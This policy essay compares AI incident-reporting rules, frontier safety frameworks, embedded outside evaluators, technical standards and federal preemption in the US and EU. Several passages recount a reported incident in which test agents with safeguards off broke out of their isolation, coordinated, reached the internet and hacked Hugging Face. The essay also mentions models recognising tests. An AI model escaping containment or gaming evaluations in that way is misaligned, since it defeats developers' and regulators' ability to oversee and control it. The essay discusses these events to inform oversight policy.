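| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | Two to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm; five for a cyberattack | Earlier warning from New York; otherwise paperwork |
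| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether the model was in internal use | The same four items | Also the chain of events, the developer's response and the root cause | Information from the EU; paperwork between the states |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Regular updates and a final report | Information |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Information only if the recipients investigate separately |

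The developer must report to New York by Thursday morning, to the EU by Saturday and to California by 16 March. If people are still in danger, both states also require it to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, and one call might satisfy both.

California's report can repeat New York's almost word for word, so it gives the authorities no new information. Copying the text takes little work, but the three deadlines run from slightly different events, so lawyers have to work out separately when each of the three periods began. New York's deadline produces an early warning, when the developer may know little, and the EU's longer, later reports add an explanation of what went wrong.

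The differences between definitions matter most, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills with their usual safeguards switched off. Narayan (2026) describes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* how the agents, which were supposed to stay isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

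California said this incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's law was not yet in force, but its definition is similar and would probably have excluded the incident too.

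OpenAI did file a report in the EU, though commentators disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be, while Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the duty applied. Their disagreement shows how much work it can take to learn what a rule means. But because the EU's definition is different, a regulator received a report that California's law didn't require.

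California's attorney general still opened an investigation into the incident in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company in November, blaming inadequate safeguards for the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

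Several investigations of one incident can uncover more than a single investigation would, but they all take time from the same engineers who understand what happened. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey finds it hard even to keep track of the lawsuits and investigations that followed the July hack and similar incidents at other companies.

The American rules may also diverge. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets New York's office consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happens after an incident. Illinois has enacted its own frontier law that covers incident reporting, among other subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

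### Ways to cut the cost

Some people would solve these problems with one national law. Authorities can also reduce the costs while keeping separate rules, though each way of doing so reduces their independence somewhat.

With shared definitions, authorities agree on what terms such as "frontier model" and "loss of control" mean, and each writes the agreed wording into its own law. New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's text, and the compromise adopted much of that text (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). California's SB 53 also requires a state department to review three definitions every year, including "frontier model", and its recommendations must follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

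Matching definitions make the rules easier to learn, but a gap in one law then appears in all of them, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. Authorities can limit this by agreeing on what a term means but setting different thresholds for action. For example, California and New York could define "loss of control" the same way, but one could require a report only after an injury and the other after every escape.

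A *crosswalk* is a table that lists each requirement in one document beside the closest one in another and shows whether the match is full, partial or missing. A company that already meets the first document then has to work only on the partial and missing items.

Wasi and colleagues give an example from data protection, where the EU's GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data secure and ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, supplies controls for access and incident response. They warn that AI is harder, because ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security, while AI rules must also cover how a model behaves.

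A crosswalk leaves both documents in force, so it formally reduces their independence very little. But companies and auditors may treat a partial match as a full one, or use the same evidence for both documents, so that one badly run test could satisfy both.

Crosswalks also have to be updated as standards change. For organisations that can't follow everything, Schiff recommends choosing a framework that is good enough for their capacity and adding others in layers.

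**One report for many authorities.** The authorities agree on a common form, and the developer fills it in once. A shared system sends it to each authority, which can ask further questions and reach its own decision. In the hospital example, the developer could send a short report to all three authorities by New York's deadline, then send the fuller analysis the EU requires later.

New York already has some of what this requires. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, and New York's AI office is part of the state's financial regulator. State law lets the office share reports with other government bodies at its discretion. Sharing would not by itself excuse a developer from reporting elsewhere, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) adds New York's duties to those under other laws. Each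 authority would have to agree to accept the common report.

Wasi and colleagues propose something similar for routine information. A developer would publish a file in a fixed format, listing measurements of bias and energy use and the sources of the training data. Each regulator's software would read the same file and apply its own country's limits. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that large companies could shape the format to suit themselves, so they want it to be open and cheap to use.

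If every authority starts from the same developer's report, they all share its omissions. Both states' laws let members of the public report incidents too, but those reports can reveal omissions only if regulators compare them with the developer's. A shared system would also hold many companies' secrets in one place, so a successful attack on it would do more damage.

Under mutual recognition, two authorities agree to accept each other's approvals, as Europe's car regulators did before the Volkswagen scandal. The developer goes through only one assessment, so this saves the most duplicate work. It also gives up the most independence, because nobody looks for what the first authority missed.

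A safer agreement would let each authority test a random sample of the models the other has approved and suspend recognition when it finds a serious failure. It could also assign each developer to an authority, so that developers can't choose the more lenient one.

SB 53 provides one-way recognition of federal incident-reporting rules. Once the Office of Emergency Services has designated a suitable federal rule, a developer can tell the office that it will follow that rule instead of California's. If the developer then breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law, so the state can still take it to court. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

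California keeps the power to enforce under this arrangement, but it may not learn of an incident unless federal officials or someone else tells it, because the federal rule doesn't have to require reports to the state. New York copied most of the provision but added that a developer following the federal rule must send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. Sending the copy takes the developer almost no extra work, and it lets New York notice when the federal authorities don't act on a report.

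## How independent are AI's layers of one another?

California and New York have similar laws because one state copied the other. Copying also happens between layers. Much of what frontier AI law now requires first appeared in documents that developers wrote for themselves.

### From company policy to law

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

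Also in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, though nobody could penalise them for failing to. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six with no framework, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on devices.

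Legislators and regulators then began to require frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Signatories of the EU code of practice "commit to adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" as a way to meet this requirement.

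| | Seoul commitments | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Framework public, apart from sensitive details | Framework public, apart from trade secrets and security details | Framework goes to the EU AI Office; a public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
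| Whistleblowers | No protection | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |
| Outside assessment | Developers consider it where appropriate | Developers disclose whether they use it | The code generally requires it, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found |

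The laws also apply to companies that ignored their promises. Mistral signed the EU code, so it has to write a framework for any model that poses systemic risk.

California's SB 53 leaves the most important decision to developers, who each define the thresholds at which their models could pose a catastrophic risk and describe how they will respond. If a company promises too little, the Attorney General has little basis to object. The European Commission has more room to object, because the EU AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever a company's framework contains.

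Developers can also keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal ones. Anthropic has separate compliance documents, including a *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which has a March 2026 version listed in Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's index. The Attorney General may be unable to enforce promises that appear only in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

### What the frameworks have in common

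The web edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. They share a basic design that pairs capability thresholds with protections. Three of the most influential show how much frameworks with this design can differ.

| | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* version 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) |
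|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with an undergraduate science degree | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Other main risks | Automated research; misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; automated AI research; manipulation; models that undermine human control |
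| Assessment | Regular risk reports, some with outside review | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Tests meant to give early warning before a model reaches a threshold |
| If rivals are less careful | No promise to pause alone; a delay is likelier if Anthropic has a significant lead | May lower its safeguards if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |

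The weapons thresholds express nearly the same idea in different words, and a model that crosses one will probably cross the others soon. The differences could still matter in a borderline case. OpenAI measures the increase in capability against 2021, which stops its threshold from rising as people get used to better AI. A developer that compared each new model with last year's might never find a significant increase, even if the total over five years was very large.

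The row on rivals describes a weakness that the frameworks share. Suppose one company releases a model with almost no safeguards that can help novices make a pathogen. Other developers could then loosen their own protections at about the same time, each following its published policy. They could reasonably argue that refusing to help does little good if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But a second unsafe model still gives attackers another source, which may be cheaper, more capable or harder to shut down.

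SB 53 sets no minimum level of safeguards that would prevent a developer from including an exception in its enforceable framework that lets it relax its safeguards when rivals are careless. If the framework contains such an exception, the state has to enforce it as written. The EU Act has no such exception, so European law could act as a backstop in this case.

### Risks that several layers leave out

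A danger missing from every layer can do as much harm as an error common to all of them. The three frameworks and SB 53 focus on weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control, but the layers differ on large-scale manipulation. The EU code requires signatories to assess it and Google DeepMind tracks it, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it. A company that sells in Europe may therefore have to assess a risk that its own policy and California law would let it ignore.

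Differences between those documents don't help with risks that none of them covers, such as widespread job losses or a few AI companies gaining too much power. A company has little reason to write a policy that limits its own market share. Legislators who start from company frameworks can easily adopt their list of risks along with their format, although other laws, such as competition and employment law, may cover some of the missing risks.

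State legislators can also write their own lists. Michigan's House Bill 4668, for example, would require large developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, examined this bill and nine others in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). None of the ten legally protects researchers who use AI to look for security flaws. If fear of prosecution discourages that work, the states lose a source of warnings that doesn't depend on developers.

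### The same few evaluators

Regulators learn about unreleased models mostly from the companies that build them. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own risk assessments for models they use internally. Outside evaluators could provide separate evidence, but few organisations have the expertise, and the leading developers tend to choose the same ones.

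OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as outside testers in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR came up with safety frameworks, and it also compares them and evaluates several of the companies that wrote them.

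The tests overlap too. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. OpenAI used this measure in its outside testing of GPT-5, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used it as evidence in examining an Anthropic report. If the measure understates what models can do, it could falsely reassure both companies.

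Using one evaluator for several companies has advantages. METR can compare them by the same method, and its staff can recognise a problem at one developer that they have seen at another. The danger comes from relying on METR alone, or from hiring several evaluators who all use METR's measure.

### Access from inside

Outsiders used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this was too late to catch the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models still in development. A finished model may also recognise the test, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. Testing it also reveals little about whether the company watches its models properly. After the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their offices.

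Anthropic went first, in October 2026, when it gave company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools to six staff from METR, an outside evaluator (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that they have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators also work with its competitors and could leak it by accident.

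Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). METR can tell readers what access it had. Other evaluators get less information from Anthropic and, at the lowest tier, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on narrower terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It can use at least one unreleased OpenAI model and read the models' raw reasoning, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this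 isn't comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They must include OpenAI in any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

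Goodfire's work is harder to count as an outside check because it will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likens this to contract work, though he welcomes all four choices. METR has a broader task. It will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

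### Limits on what evaluators can publish

Both companies have reason to want some control over what evaluators publish, because evaluators may see valuable secrets and then work for a rival. The companies sought strict control until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). One idea under discussion was to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. This would make the companies less dependent on the same evaluators, but there are so few qualified organisations that some developers might be left with none.

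OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

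Anthropic's redactions have already affected one report, METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider power than the one it described in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic left METR's main conclusions about risk alone but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to keep out information that could speed up other developers.

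When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined on 4 December to give it the full report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Members of Parliament therefore have to trust METR, whose evidence came from Anthropic.

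METR has nevertheless used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. Someone who read only the public report could not have known the estimate was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

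METR's review of another section was more critical. As 春夏冬 reports, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic could have blocked this review but removed nothing from it. METR's reviews are the best evidence so far that an outside evaluator can add a separate judgement even when the developer supplies the facts.

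Payment could weaken that separation. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consulting firm, directly for its work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the industry has no settled way to fund evaluators. Anthropic would prefer a pooled or government fund, and it plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators. A fund would remove evaluators' incentive to please developers, like the one the Office of Thrift Supervision had to please Washington Mutual, provided the developers didn't choose who received the money.

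Evaluators have also started to set minimum terms for themselves. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* describes AEF-1, a standard for the conditions of independent evaluations, which Transluce will use to report the conditions of its pilot. A six-week pilot doesn't meet the recommendations in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which are continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and clear ways to escalate a concern.

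### When a standard stands in for the law

In the EU, a company can show that it has obeyed the law by following a technical standard. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that turns a legal requirement into practical steps. Once the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a *harmonised standard*. A company that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

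Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act requires the software to be appropriately accurate but gives no figure. If a harmonised standard set out how to measure accuracy, the company could follow it and be fairly sure of complying in every EU country. This would avoid many disputes, but it would also make enforcement of the Act depend on the standard. If the standard's method missed errors that affect disabled applicants, regulators would still start by presuming that the software was accurate enough.

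ISO/IEC 42001 has a different purpose from the Act, which makes it a poor fit as a harmonised standard even though it already covered how organisations manage AI. It helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, among other things, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever those objectives are. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects a small group might pose little risk to a company's goals and still break the law. The Act also requires quality management for specific products, from design to monitoring after sale, while ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organisation is run.

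The European committee therefore drafted a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286, and released it for public comment in October 2025. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse much of its documentation, but the certificate doesn't create a presumption that the company complies with the Act.

Developers can rely on the code of practice to show that they meet their duties for general-purpose models, but unlike a harmonised standard, it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

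Many of the experts who draft standards work for technology companies or consultancies, which can afford to pay for years of meetings. Their knowledge is useful, but their involvement also lets industry habits spread through several layers. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they take account of both standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If companies' habits shape a standard and legislators then refer companies to it, the law may only require companies to do what they already do.

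### In defence of convergence

Supporters of convergence can reply that the layers resemble one another because people have learned what works. Hardly anyone objects to testing a model for dangerous abilities or deciding in advance what to do if it has them. If legislators had ignored the frameworks, they might have written rules that engineers couldn't follow. Because California started from them, developers could begin complying with its law almost immediately.

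Agreement also makes enforcement easier, because a prosecutor can check a company's conduct against a written procedure more easily than against a general duty to be careful. Shared evaluation methods also let outsiders compare companies. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, complained that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

This is a good defence of common definitions and a common format, but a weaker one of the thresholds and tests themselves. Most of the twelve companies wrote their frameworks after reading those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all followed METR's proposal, so their agreement isn't the strong evidence it would be if they had reached the same view separately. The companies also converged on the clauses that let developers respond to careless rivals, which may reflect commercial pressure more than good practice.

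### Which layers now act as separate checks?

California's law is a separate check on whether developers keep their promises, but it does little to test whether those promises are adequate. Its whistleblower protection may be more valuable than the documents it requires, because employees can tell the state about problems their managers left out of them. Engineers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant played a similar role.

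The EU comes closest to providing a second opinion on the risks themselves. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, demand information, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its judgement will be independent only as far as it uses those powers. If its AI Office mainly reads developers' reports and hires the evaluators that developers already use, it will repeat much of the work they have already done.

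Technical standards provide a separate check only on how a company manages its work. The Council of Europe's convention is not a check on anyone until it takes effect. METR's team at Anthropic makes its own judgement, but relies almost entirely on information from Anthropic. The team cannot stop a release, and no law requires Anthropic to keep it there.

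## Should one national or regional law replace many AI laws?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and a single act of Congress could displace all three. Members of both parties have proposed such an act, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

### Two years of attempts

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, without creating federal duties in their place. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill. Later that year, supporters failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

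President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or an agency using powers Congress gave it. Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, reports that the order therefore also directed a White House office to recommend a federal law that would displace state ones.

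On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft included federal duties. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the draft also provided for outside companies to evaluate developers' efforts to reduce risk.

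Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the bar on state laws.

The sponsors spent seven weeks on comments and narrowed the bar, according to Capitol Releases. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. The sponsors introduced the new version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees that day, the last step listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

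The Senate worked on its own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a September Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the talks the most likely route to a law in 2026 but reported disputes over how far the law should go.

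Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January, when any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses. Trahan issued a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In a letter of the same date, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asked the next Senate majority leader for a plan on AI regulation from the first day, including outside evaluation of models. The letter doesn't mention state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections, though a federal standard may join it.

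### One duty under a floor and under a ceiling

Suppose Congress requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 15 days. That requirement is a floor if the law adds "States may require earlier or fuller reports", and a ceiling if it adds "States may not impose any other duty to report incidents". Congress can also set a ceiling and let state attorneys general enforce the federal duty.

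| Situation | Floor | Ceiling | Ceiling that states can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York wants reports within 72 hours | New York's deadline also applies | 15 days everywhere | 15 days everywhere |
| A developer never reports, and federal officials do nothing | A state can sue under its own reporting law | No state can sue over the missing report | A state can sue under the federal law |
| The federal definition misses a new kind of incident | A state can cover it | No state can cover it | No state can cover it |

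*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, lets states enforce its rules but not add to them in three areas. It forbids any state law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their rules for people and companies that use AI, their protections for children, and control over what their own agencies buy. The ban on new state obligations has no end date, whereas the one in the June draft would have lasted three years.

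The word "new" is ambiguous. It might protect laws that states have already passed, or it might cover every duty that goes beyond the federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office supports the second reading, since it says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But judges interpret the text of an act, so a developer and a state could still spend years arguing over what the word means.

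### The case for one law

Developers usually release the same model in every state, so a second state's paperwork adds cost without giving people in that state a different product. If the evidence on fragmented federal regulation also holds for AI, small companies would save the most from a single rulebook. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, quotes his co-sponsor Scott Peters contrasting clear, uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork."

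Expertise is scarce too. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government, gets about $15 million a year. The June draft would have authorised $100 million and let the centre pay above normal government salaries, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. Fifty states can't each hire a team that understands both virology and machine learning, and they would be competing to hire the same people.

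Some of the evidence is also secret. Whether a model would help a terrorist group make a weapon depends partly on what the group already knows, and intelligence agencies may not be able to share that with a state office. Only the federal government can negotiate with China or promise an ally that American developers will meet a common standard.

"Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," Obernolte and Trahan write in a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. This is a good argument for a national floor. If a model released under a weak state law can start an epidemic anywhere, every state should have to meet a minimum standard, but that doesn't mean California should be barred from asking for more. The argument for a ceiling is that a strict rule in a large state governs people elsewhere who never voted for the legislators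 who wrote it.

Lawmakers can also offer uniformity in exchange for stricter rules. AI developers might accept a demanding federal law to escape the state ones, much as carmakers did in 2009. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is more demanding than California's SB 53 in several ways. It would order a Commerce Department official to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 sets no minimum level of safeguards. It would also make the largest developers hire a licensed outside body to judge whether they have reduced catastrophic risk enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

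The federal definition of an incident is also wider. Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so the July attack on Hugging Face may well have qualified. On this point, the federal ceiling would be higher than current state laws.

### The case for keeping state law

If federal law bars states from setting stricter rules, everyone depends on federal officials to do their job. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" on technology while Congress stalled.

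Mortgage lending provides a test of that argument. In 2004 the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks, exempted those banks from most state laws against predatory lending. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012) compared exempt lenders with lenders that weren't exempt. In states with strong laws, the exempt lenders' mortgages became riskier after the change. Lending standards were falling everywhere at the time, so the comparison can't rule out every other explanation, but the result is consistent with the worry that blocking stricter state laws without much federal enforcement leaves people less safe than before.

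The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this worry by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law. But under the bill's rules on outside verification, a state can't sue a developer while the federal Attorney General has a case against it over the same violation, and a state case that came first has to wait. If the federal government pursued its case slowly or half-heartedly, it could therefore hold up a state that was determined to enforce the law. The state could resume its case only if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits.

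State attorneys general also can't do the work of the federal offices that the bill relies on. If the Commerce Department licenses no outside verifiers, the largest developers have nobody to hire. Under the bill, the federal government, including the President, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's emergency orders. That protects developers from improvised orders, but if the Secretary makes a mistake, no other federal official can step in.

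The bill's thresholds are another weakness. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the official summary describes a power to raise that threshold by rule but mentions no power to lower it. If more efficient training produces dangerous models below that threshold, neither the Commerce Department nor a state could apply the disclosure, auditing and reporting rules to them, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

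Congress has been slow to replace state AI laws with a national one. Three states enacted frontier AI laws while Congress was still debating one. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), at the end of September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

A single regulator also gives lobbyists a single target, as Elinor Ostrom's argument about capture implies. If federal law were a floor, a company that persuaded the Commerce Department to write weak requirements would still have to follow California's law, but if it were a ceiling, California couldn't require anything stricter. States can give way to lobbying too, and companies can threaten to leave a state more credibly than they can threaten to leave the country, but capturing one state doesn't weaken the law in another.

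A ceiling can remove protections by accident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's protection for safety staff might survive, since retaliation against employees isn't among the three areas the bill closes to states, but the bill would be safer if it explicitly preserved that protection.

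### Are the states laboratories?

The best-known argument for letting states differ comes from Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. In 1932 the court struck down an Oklahoma law that let the state refuse licences to new ice companies. Brandeis dissented, writing that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

The law professor Yair Listokin made the idea more precise in *Learning Through Policy Variation* (2008). He argues that a legislature that can reverse its choice should often prefer a policy with a much more uncertain result to a predictable one with the same average result, because it can keep the policy if it succeeds and drop it if it fails.

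Several states trying different policies at once get a similar benefit. If the policies' results are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of two is expected to beat the average by about 0.6 standard deviations, the best of five by about 1.2, and the best of ten by about 1.5, so the first few trials bring most of the gain.

For example, suppose five states use different methods to find dangerous models, the average method catches 60 of every 100, and s is 10. The best state can expect to catch about 72. If the others then adopt its method, the average rises by about 12. To do as well, a national regulator that picks one method at the start would have to choose one that catches 12 more than the average. Its greater expertise might make that possible, but it would never find out what its method had missed.

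The gain depends on conditions that AI policy may not meet.

Someone has to measure the results accurately. If the measurements contain random errors with the same standard deviation as the real differences, the state that looks best often isn't, and copying it gains about eight models per 100 instead of 12. If the errors are three times as large, the gain falls below four. The errors would be even larger for rare catastrophes.

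The policies also have to differ. If the five states copy so much from one another that s falls from 10 to 5, the gain halves. Some copying has already happened. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the Illinois law as a response to similar ones in California and New York.

Other states have to adopt the method that worked, which they may not do if companies lobby for the cheapest one. Failures also have to be reversible. In the same calculation, the best of five states is 12 above the average and the worst is 12 below it, at about 48. If a model that gets past the worst state's checks harms people in all five, the experiment doesn't meet Brandeis's condition that it pose no risk to the rest of the country. Experiments with report forms and audit methods are easy to reverse, but a state that dropped its safeguards as an experiment might not get the chance to restore them.

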